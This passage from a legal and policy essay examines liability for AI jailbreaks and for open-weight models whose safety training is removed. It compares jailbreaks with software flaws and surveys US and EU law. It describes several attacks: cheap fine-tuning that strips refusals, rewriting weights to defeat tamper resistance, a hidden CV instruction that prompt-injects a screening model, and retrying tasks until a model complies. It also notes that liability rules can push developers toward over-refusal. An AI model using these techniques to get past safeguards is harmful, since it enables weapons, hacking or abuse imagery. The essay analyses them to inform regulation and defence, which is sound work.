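The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has been stricter than the courts. It has treated poor security as an unfair business practice and false claims about security as deception. In 2008 and 2009 hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times and took the payment card details of more than 600,000 customers. Wyndham argued that it was itself a victim of crime. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC's case go ahead, reasoning that a company can be liable for foreseeable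 harm even if someone else caused it more directly.

The FTC has also pursued manufacturers. In 2016 it settled with ASUS, whose home routers had flaws that let intruders reach customers' stored files, and the company agreed to 20 years of independent security audits. But the largest payments have come from companies that ran software carelessly. In 2017 the credit bureau Equifax failed to install an available fix for Apache Struts, a free program, and hackers took the data of about 147 million people. The volunteers who wrote Struts paid nothing, but Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million to settle with the FTC, another federal agency and the states.

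The distinction between writing software and operating it matters for AI, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers does both. It holds the records of what users do and can install a fix itself. The case against a developer that ignores a reported jailbreak is therefore closer to the case against Equifax than to one against the programmers who wrote Struts.

The FTC's record also shows how a minimum standard can develop without new legislation. Musser cites a review of 47 FTC cases suggesting that the agency has demanded a consistent set of basic practices while adapting them over time. But the FTC acts only occasionally, its authority over cybersecurity remains disputed, and victims usually receive no compensation from its cases. The Equifax settlement was an exception because it included a fund for consumers.

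Regulators have had more success against false statements about security than against poor security itself. In 2024 a federal court let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sue the software company SolarWinds over misleading security statements, but rejected the SEC's argument that the securities laws require good security. The SEC later dropped the case. The states suing OpenAI have also focused on what the company told the public about its safeguards.

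### The attempt to make software companies pay

In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to plan the country's response to cyberattacks, proposed making software vendors liable for attacks through vulnerabilities they knew about and had not fixed. A vendor would have 90 days to release a fix, and damages could not exceed 15% of its annual revenue.

Musser doubts that this cap would protect vendors, because it seems to apply to each lawsuit separately. SolarWinds had 425 of the 500 largest American companies as customers when hackers compromised its software in 2020. If each had sued and won the maximum of 15% of SolarWinds' annual revenue, the company would have owed nearly 64 times that revenue.

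The deadline also gives a vendor that is liable for vulnerabilities but not for other bugs a reason to rush out a fix, even if it harms customers more than attackers would have. Intel once fixed a vulnerability in some of its processors with an update that slowed them by up to 50%. Customers sued, and a court dismissed their negligence claims under the economic loss rule.

AI developers face the same choice when they make a filter stricter. If they had to pay for every successful jailbreak but not for refusing harmless requests, they would have a strong reason to refuse too much. The Hand test avoids this problem if courts count the refusal of harmless requests as part of the burden of a precaution.

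The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 went further than the Solarium Commission by calling for legislation that would make vendors liable for insecure software and stop those with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers* quotes the strategy's promise of a safe harbour, which would protect companies from liability if they followed set practices to "securely develop and maintain" their products.

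Congress never passed such a law. In March 2026 the Trump administration published a strategy that abandons the plan, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy for America and Related Executive Order* (2026). The strategy, *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (White House, 2026), promises to "address liability" without explaining how. Since the phrase appears beside a promise to reduce the burden of regulation, it probably means less liability for companies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the administration had already reversed a plan for stricter security requirements on companies that sell software to the government.

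Some senators would reduce liability further. In EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, published in November 2026, Alan Butler, who runs the privacy organisation, criticises a telecommunications bill that would limit major technology firms' liability and states' power to act against them. He objects to the timing because AI systems are now finding vulnerabilities at an alarming rate.

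### A minimum standard and a safe harbour

Jim Dempsey, a cybersecurity lawyer at Stanford, makes the most developed proposal for software liability in *Standards for Software Liability*. He argues that negligence, product liability and warranty law all require deciding how buggy is too buggy, and he divides flaws into three groups. Makers would be automatically liable for well-known flaws that they should have found, such as those on a public list of common weaknesses. They would not be liable for flaws too obscure for any reasonable maker to find. Courts would judge the flaws in between, much as they judge the design of cars, but a maker that had followed good development practices could claim a safe harbour.

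Weaknesses in AI models can be sorted in a similar way. A public jailbreak that still works unchanged on a company's next model, as one did on DeepSeek's, belongs in the first group. An attack on Anthropic's classifiers that took skilled testers 30 hours to find is closer to the second. The weaknesses that FAR.AI found in Grok and Gemini for a few hundred dollars fall in between. FAR.AI's minimum standard would serve the same purpose as Dempsey's list.

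Bambauer and Teplinsky (2024), in *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability*, also favour a safe harbour that gives complete immunity to makers that follow set practices. They compare it with American copyright law, which protects online services from liability for their users' posts if the services remove infringing material when notified. Nearly all such services comply because they value the certainty. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, has suggested that safe harbours could also be useful in AI, for both developers and independent researchers.

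Musser objects that a fixed list of good practices will demand too much of some companies and too little of others, because reasonable security depends on who is likely to attack and what they could do. The objection is especially strong for AI, where the same checklist might cover a homework helper and a model that can find new ways into computer networks. A developer can also follow a good process and still release a worse model, as Anthropic did when Fable 5.1 proved easier to persuade than Fable 5. A safe harbour for AI would work better if it depended on tests of each release and ended once the developer left a reported jailbreak unfixed for too long.

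Some critics also object to liability altogether. In the R Street Institute's *Software liability*, the researcher Pugh worries that people would exploit a vague law for money and set companies up to fail. The fear is reasonable, but it is a better argument for clear rules than for no rules. *Software Liability and Insurance* (Woods, 2024) notes that technology vendors already buy insurance against claims over errors in their products, so they have some experience of managing this kind of risk.

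Musser would have software makers owe a duty to guard against flaws only to people with whom they have a contract or something close to it, as accountants and lawyers generally do when their mistakes cost clients money. Applied to a jailbreak, this rule would let a business recover from the company that supplied its assistant, but would not let a hospital recover from the supplier of a chatbot that criminals used to attack it. The proposal is defensible for purely financial claims, but it would be a poor rule for injuries because it would revive a limit that courts have abandoned. Manufacturers were once liable only to their direct buyers, but now owe a duty to later buyers too.

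### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has chosen to regulate product security through its Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024 and covers nearly all hardware and software products that connect to other devices or networks. From December 2027, manufacturers must not put products with known exploitable vulnerabilities on the EU market. They must also assess the risks of their products and supply security updates, usually for at least five years. Companies that break the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

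Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The Act treats volunteers who write free software much more leniently than companies. Victims must seek compensation under separate rules, such as the EU's Product Liability Directive.

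It is unclear how far the Act applies to jailbreaks. It covers products that people install or connect, and the remote computing those products need to work. It may therefore cover a model behind a phone app, but probably not one that people use only through a website. Prompt injection that makes an assistant leak files looks like an ordinary vulnerability. A jailbreak that gets a model to describe a weapon is harder to classify that way, because nobody has broken into a system.

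A literal ban on known jailbreaks would also keep every general-purpose assistant off the market, since the UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. The Act avoids such an absolute result for software by tying its requirements to each product's risk assessment. The narrower idea that a company should not release a product that a well-known attack still defeats is the part of the ban that best applies to jailbreaks. The reporting duty is easier to apply, because developers can report that criminals are using a jailbreak even if they cannot yet stop it completely.

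### How jailbreaks differ from software flaws

| | Flaw in ordinary software | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Usually a particular mistake in the code | Behaviour that the model learned in training |
| Effect of a fix | Usually removes the flaw | Often blocks one method and its close variants |
| Who installs the fix | Often each customer | The developer, for everyone, if it runs the model |
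| Typical loss | Money or data | Money or data, sometimes injury or death |
| Typical victim | A customer who accepted a licence | Often a stranger who agreed to nothing |

AI developers' best argument rests on the first two rows. A programmer can usually find the faulty lines and correct them, and anyone can check the correction. An AI developer that trains a new filter may block the reported jailbreak almost completely but leave the underlying behaviour in the model, where another attacker can reach it by a different route. A rule that treats every repeat as a failure to fix a known flaw would therefore be unfair to AI developers. The contrast isn't absolute, because software fixes can also introduce new flaws, and attackers can sometimes get around a hasty fix.

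The difference also makes it harder to say what a developer knew. The US government keeps a public National Vulnerability Database, and some safe-harbour proposals would protect makers that check their code against it before release. No comparable public list exists for jailbreaks, although FAR.AI's collection of 67 techniques is a start. Security researchers usually publish the details of a software flaw after the maker has fixed it. Publishing a jailbreak is riskier, because it may still work in a slightly altered form or against another company's model. Both industries pay outsiders to report weaknesses, but Google excludes jailbreaks from its programme for security flaws. Researchers therefore cannot assume that the usual practices of software security apply to jailbreaks.

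Legal definitions of vulnerability may also miss jailbreaks. Musser discusses an experiment in which a few pieces of tape on a stop sign made an image-recognition system classify it as a speed limit sign. Nobody bypassed a password or other formal barrier, so it is unclear whether the tape counts as an attack on a vulnerability. A statute that copied the software definition would cover an assistant that leaks confidential files but not a chatbot that helps plan a poisoning, even though the chatbot's failure is worse.

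Proposals that make companies pay only when an attacker exploits a vulnerability can miss the more careless company, as Musser shows by comparing the CrowdStrike outage with the NotPetya attack of 2017. In the NotPetya attack, which also caused about $10 billion in losses, Russian state-backed hackers slipped malicious code into accounting software from a small Ukrainian company, Linkos Group. Linkos probably could not have stopped them, yet most proposals would expose it to lawsuits but not CrowdStrike, because CrowdStrike's error was not a vulnerability. Liability for jailbreaks alone would have the same defect, because xAI would be liable when someone tricked Grok into undressing a person in a photograph but not when Grok did so on request.

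The remaining rows of the table mostly favour liability. Licence terms cannot bind a stranger, so a developer cannot rely on them against a jailbreaker's victim. They are still useful against a business whose own assistant followed a hidden instruction. The economic loss rule offers no protection in the Raine or Joshi cases, because people died. It could still stop a hospital from recovering income lost in a cyberattack, but a patient injured in the same attack could sue.

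Software makers have long been able to fairly blame customers who fail to install an available fix for what follows. Developers that run their own models also lose this excuse, because their customers have nothing to install and one change protects everyone who uses the model. But a careless change can harm everyone at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024, so a developer that rushes out a new filter should first try it on a small share of its traffic.

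## Open-weight models whose safety training is removed

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), it can no longer fix or recall the copies people download. Its responsibility therefore depends almost entirely on what it did before the release.

### How safeguards come off

The filters around a commercial model are separate programs that run on the company's servers. A company can publish similar filters alongside an open-weight model, but anyone who downloads the model can switch them off. Only the refusals trained into the weights come with every copy, and further training can undo those.

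Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a small set of examples. Businesses use it to teach a model about their products, for example, but it can also teach a model to stop refusing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts a 2023 attack by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues that worked on both Meta's open Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples and less than 20 cents' worth of training were enough.

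Newer open models are no safer in this respect. Researchers from the University of Waterloo, FAR.AI and elsewhere modified all 21 popular models they tested to get past their safeguards, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. FAR.AI's summary of the talk by Davies describes open-weight models as about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, but that ratio depends on the closed model chosen for comparison. The UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models took much less time to break than well-defended closed models, but about as long as poorly defended ones.

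OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o when an update proved faulty in April 2025. It could not do the same for copies that people had downloaded of gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released that August. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people were downloading the larger version more than three million times a month.

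### Attempts at lasting safeguards

Researchers have tried to make models that stay safe when other people retrain them. One approach, unlearning, tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), unlearning has tended to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods.

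Other methods train a model to resist retraining. Their inventors often report that the protection survived retraining on thousands of harmful examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the same defences, the best lasted only several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. A court should therefore be wary of a developer's own claim that its safeguards are durable.

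O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried instead to keep a model from learning dangerous material. They targeted biology that is harmless in itself but close to what someone making a weapon would need. A simple program searched the training documents for listed terms, and its strictest version dropped every document that contained at least two, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main round of training. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

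The filtered models had little knowledge of the chosen topics and lost no measurable ability elsewhere. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier methods withstood. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or by a search tool. An additional defence reduced this problem, but nothing the team tried withstood retraining combined with supplied information.

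A later result casts doubt on the filtered model's resistance to retraining. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, rewrote the model in a mathematically equivalent form that gives the same answers but is easier to retrain. After 293 steps, the rewritten model correctly answered 69.3% of the questions used in the retraining, compared with 58.5% for the filtered model in its original form and 68.9% for a model that had never been filtered.

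On questions kept out of the retraining, the rewritten model still scored lower than the unfiltered one, 54.0% against 60.0%. The test was also far shorter than O'Brien and colleagues' longest and used only three runs for each model. It shows that a model's lack of knowledge doesn't guarantee slow relearning, but not that filtering is useless. An attacker who knows a better method may need much less time than a developer's tests suggest.

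Filtering training data also works better for some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can prevent a model from learning a whole scientific field, but does little to make refusals or politeness last. It would hardly protect a teenager in crisis, because a harmful conversation about suicide does not depend on specialist knowledge. Filtering out hacking knowledge poses a different problem, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

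In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyber-related material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a version without the cuts. The company's previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). So the extra training raised the score by about 57 points, and leaving out the cyber material reduced that gain by fewer than ten.

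### Who is responsible for a stripped copy

Someone who strips a model's safeguards and uses it to hurt people is the direct wrongdoer. The company that released the model has a reasonable defence, because it trained the model to refuse and a stranger deliberately undid that work. People would not normally blame a carmaker for a death caused by a mechanic who cut the car's brakes.

The comparison works only because cutting brakes is rare and carmakers don't expect it. Casper and colleagues estimate that even a model that resists thousands of training steps may take only minutes and tens of dollars to retrain. Thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards already exist, and modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. A company that releases a capable model today can expect others to remove its safeguards. Tracing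 requires that kind of foresight when it bases responsibility on the earlier choice to release.

The Hand test shows how much it matters that a developer cannot take back published weights. Suppose a model has a weakness that causes an expected loss of $1 million a month. If the developer runs the model itself and fixes the weakness after two months, the expected loss is $2 million. If it has published the weights and people use them for three years, the expected loss is $36 million. A $10 million test that would have caught the weakness before launch is too expensive in the first case and clearly worth it in the second.

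An open-weight model's refusals are weak evidence that its developer was careful, because users can remove them. What the model can do without them matters most. The release was probably reasonable if a copy without refusals could not help anyone do serious damage, however easy the refusals were to remove. But if that copy could help someone build a weapon, the developer cannot excuse itself by pointing to refusals it knew would not last.

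Refusals still have some value. Bengio and colleagues note that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove them, and worry mainly about determined attackers. Refusals also protect people who use a product built on an open model and never modify its weights. But once one skilled person has uploaded a copy with the refusals removed, others can use it without knowing how to remove them.

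People may remove a model's safety training for very different reasons, some of them good. Franco used a model without safety training to test Anthropic's safeguards, and security specialists need models that don't refuse ordinary work. A researcher can often do such work without publishing the modified model. OpenAI, for example, did not publish the versions of gpt-oss that it stripped of safety training for testing. Someone who does publish such a model makes much the same choice as the original developer, knowing that strangers will use it, and also removes a protection. That person is responsible for foreseeable harm unless there was a good reason to publish.

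Other people who modify a model may weaken its safety training by accident. Casper and colleagues warn that even fine-tuning on harmless material can bring out harmful behaviour. A clinic that trains an open model on its own leaflets might weaken the refusals without noticing. The clinic would be careless to then offer the model to patients without testing it again, and the original developer would be careless if it knew of the danger and gave no warning.

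A victim may not be able to show which model an attacker used, since copies pass through many hands. Researchers are working on ways to identify a model from patterns in its weights or behaviour, and to trace which model it came from. If these methods become reliable, they could help courts distinguish the original developer's actions from a later modifier's. They would not help if the attacker kept the altered copy private and left no trace of it.

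*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that a focus on weights misses the real weakness, because companies also let customers fine-tune closed models. Qi and colleagues' attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo supports this objection, and a company that sells fine-tuning deserves the same scrutiny as one that releases weights. But the company selling fine-tuning can inspect the examples that customers submit, put filters around the altered model and close accounts. These checks are imperfect because customers may disguise their examples, but the developer of an open-weight model has none of them.

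### What care means before a release

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers who release model weights must accept safety responsibilities as part of openness. The most direct way is to build the most dangerous version of the model before anyone else can. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, taking the role of an expert attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

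"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" describes how OpenAI researchers retrained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests. Its refusals fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. The researchers then trained it further in biology, using a web browser, and in hacking, using simulated exercises. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model did one point better than the company's closed o3 model on one measure and worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

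According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked before the release whether attackers could retrain the model to reach the High level. Its safety advisers concluded that attackers could not. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well.

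Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it for malicious fine-tuning before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment must include such fine-tuning. Measuring only how often the original model refuses is not enough, because determined attackers will use a modified version.

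OpenAI's test has limits, because the company judged its own model and had an interest in releasing it. The test also covered only the methods known at the time, and attackers can try new ones on the same weights for years. Rosati and colleagues, for example, published their result more than a year after O'Brien and colleagues released the filtered models. A careful developer would therefore want a wide margin between the worst version of its model and the level it considers dangerous.

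The gpt-oss study also suggests that removing only part of the dangerous material from training data has little effect. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as a similar model without the cut. O'Brien and colleagues removed far more, and their filtering took less than 1% of the computing used in training. The computing required is therefore a poor reason to skip filtering, although a strict filter also removes harmless science.

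A developer can also release a model in stages, first offering access through its own computers and publishing the weights later. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 this way on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July. Between those dates, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model's hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

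The two institutes published these results on 23 July, four days before the deadline for releasing the weights. A staged release protects people only if the developer would change its plans after bad results, and four days is hardly enough to retrain a model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced a similar schedule in October, with the model available immediately and the weights due by 4 November. A longer gap and an agreed list of findings that would delay the release of the weights would be better evidence of care.

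### What a release gives and what it adds to the danger

Any judgement of a release has to count its benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. No provider can change or withdraw the model the way Anthropic did with Fable 5. Open weights also allow some safety research, including the study of how safeguards fail, and let smaller companies compete.

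Open-weight models are also often cheaper. In the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in 2026, one long hacking test cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's models, $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. Lower prices let attackers afford more attempts. The institute's testers met few refusals, and when DeepSeek's model did refuse, repeating the same task a few times was enough for it to comply.

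Developers often argue that a release does little harm because similar models are already available. This is a fair argument about a single release. Moonshot promised not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored below the 85.7% reached by DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model. If the test is a good guide, an attacker who wanted an open model for hacking already had a slightly better one.

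The argument weakens when every developer uses it. If each of ten releases is three points better than the best open model before it, no single release adds much, but together they add 30 points. The comparison also has to be with models that are equally easy to misuse. A closed model may be better at hacking than any open one, but if its filters stop most attackers, its existence doesn't make the open model harmless. Moonshot's promise refers to the absolute frontier, which includes closed models, so it would allow a release that greatly extended what people can do with unfiltered models.

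A comparison between open models also misses the harm that releasing one can do to closed models. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, whose developers could notice and block attackers who experimented on them directly. A release can therefore weaken other companies' safeguards as well as the developer's own.

Holding a model back delays the danger but doesn't remove it. The UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A developer whose release would considerably shorten the time defenders have to prepare needs a stronger reason to publish than one whose model matches what people can already download.

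### SB 1047 and modified copies

California's legislature tried to decide by statute who is responsible for altered copies of a model. SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure. The duty would have extended to "covered model derivatives", which included copies that other people had modified.

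A person who fine-tuned such a model would have become the developer of a new one only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Removing a model's refusals costs far less, so the original developer's duty would have covered copies altered in this way. Even the attacker that Wallace and colleagues imagined, with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, would have stayed below the threshold.

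Opponents feared that the bill would end open releases, because no company can control what strangers do with its model. But the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee against harm, and developers would have had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. It also excluded harm from information that people could reasonably get from public sources. Even so, a company would have struggled to justify publishing a model's weights if its worst-case test had found a serious danger.

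Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His objection supports choosing a different threshold, but it doesn't justify excusing developers from thinking about modified copies.

### European rules for open models

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, so it matters whether someone who modifies a model counts as one. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack used 300 million tokens on models trained on 550 billion, or about one token for every 1,800. By that measure, someone who strips a model's safeguards falls far below the threshold.

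A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply and spares thousands of small businesses paperwork when they adapt a model. But the amount of computing used to change a model doesn't show how dangerous the change is. Someone can turn a cautious model into one that helps with anything while staying below the threshold, and so take on none of a provider's duties, though they remain answerable under criminal law for what they do with the model.

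The AI Act also relaxes its rules for open models. Providers that publish the weights under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare the technical documents that other providers must supply to regulators and business customers. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does so. The makers of the most capable open models are therefore not exempt, but the maker of a smaller model that is good at one dangerous task might be.

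Compensation comes under separate rules. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption was meant to protect volunteers, but it could also cover a student who, as a hobby, publishes a model with its safety training removed. A company that builds such a model into a product it sells would be liable for defects in the whole product, including the model.

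It is less clear how the exemption applies to a company that gives its weights away to attract customers to its paid services. Charging for the software would make the supply commercial, and so would collecting personal data in return for it, with narrow exceptions. A free release that is part of a business strategy looks commercial too, but courts will have to decide. If the exemption doesn't apply, the company could still argue that its model became defective only when somebody altered it. An injured person would answer that the model was defective from the start because its safeguards could be removed in minutes.

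The Directive also treats as the manufacturer anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it to others. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a modification counts as substantial only if it increases the risk and the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee it. Removing a model's safeguards clearly increases the risk. But a developer that tested a version without safeguards before release, as OpenAI did, has foreseen that change, so the person who removes them might not count as a manufacturer. Testing could then leave the developer as the only manufacturer a victim can sue.

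## Legal duties to test and harden models

Laws in Europe and in some American states now require the largest developers to test their models and plan for misuse. Such laws can require either effort or a particular result. French lawyers call the first an obligation of means, such as a surgeon's duty to operate with care without promising a cure, and the second an obligation of result, such as a removal firm's duty to deliver a piano. For AI models, an obligation of means requires the developer to test, document and report, while an obligation of result requires the developer to produce a model that resists attack.

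### The European Union's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act comes fairly close to a duty of result. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, marks exams or assesses people for loans. These systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lives. They must also be resilient against outsiders who exploit their weaknesses to change what they do. Where appropriate, the maker must take measures against inputs designed to make the model produce errors.

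Article 15 of the EU AI Act clearly applies when a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the screening model to rank them first, because this is prompt injection by an outsider. The article fits jailbreaks less well, because its rule on attacks concerns "unauthorised third parties" and the person who jailbreaks a system is often an authorised user. For example, a recruiter with a login might trick the same software into revealing an applicant's medical history. The maker would still owe an appropriate level of robustness, but the rule on attacks might not help the applicant.

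The word "appropriate" keeps Article 15 from being a strict duty of result, and the Act sets no numerical threshold. European standards bodies were supposed to fill in the detail, and their slow progress was a main reason EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products. Once the rules apply, a maker that breaks Article 15 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

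Article 55, which the Omnibus did not postpone, covers the most capable of the models behind general chatbots, those that the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document the evaluations. They must also reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since 2 August 2026, again up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

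Article 55 mostly concerns process. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, adds a standard for the safeguards themselves. Its chapter on safety and security requires them to withstand pressure from attackers, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

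How robust a model must be depends on the level of risk the company has decided to accept, which it must define in advance and justify. It also depends on how the company releases the model, so the developer of an open-weight model would have to show that the model is acceptably safe even with its refusals removed.

The Omnibus also added two bans that target an outcome directly. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, they apply to AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and to systems that generate child sexual abuse material. They took effect on 2 December 2026, less than a year after the scandal over Grok's images. If regulators applied the bans to every system that somebody could trick into making such an image, no general image generator could stay on sale. So they will have to decide how good a system's safeguards must be, just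 as they must when they interpret the word "appropriate".

### California and New York

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. He convened a working group between the two bills to design a framework for the largest models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

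A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must explain how the company identifies dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside testers and how it decides whether the safeguards are adequate before release. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments.

SB 53 sets no standard for how well a safeguard must work. A company breaks the law if it fails to follow its own plan, so it can be fined for skipping strict tests it promised, but not for promising little and doing it. It may also weaken its plan if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Publication puts some pressure on companies, since customers and rivals can see a weak plan. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made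 them reasonably and in good faith.

Most jailbreaks fall outside the law, which defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A jailbreak that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent would qualify. If a criminal uses a jailbroken model to write attack code but directs the attack personally, the jailbreak would probably not qualify, whatever the damage. Adam Raine's death and the shooting at Florida State University are also far below the threshold.

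SB 53 does not require developers to report jailbreaks either. They must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But for misuse, an incident means harm that has already happened, so a company need not tell anyone if a researcher sends it a universal jailbreak for weapons questions. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is stricter for ordinary software, because manufacturers must report a flaw once they know that attackers are exploiting it.

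A large developer that breaks SB 53 faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in under half an hour, and could be fined up to $600 million for breaching Article 55. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers may matter more than its penalties. If employees who assess catastrophic risks report a serious danger or a breach of the law, the developer may not punish them. These employees are the most likely to know whether a company follows its plan.

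The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended this year, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same thresholds as California's law and requires the same kind of plan. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and large developers have to register with it and pay towards its costs.

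Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amendment also removed the Act's closest provision to a duty of result. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In May 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced *An Act to amend the general business law*, which would set minimum standards for developers' plans and so prevent a company from meeting its duty by promising very little.

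| Rule | Who is bound | Robustness required | Maximum fine | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Makers of high-risk systems | An "appropriate" level, and resilience to outside attack | €15 million or 3% of turnover | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing and reduction of the risks found | €15 million or 3% of turnover | August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
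| SB 53 | Mainly developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Whatever the company's plan promises | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | As in California | Whatever the company's plan promises | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |

### Federal law and the states

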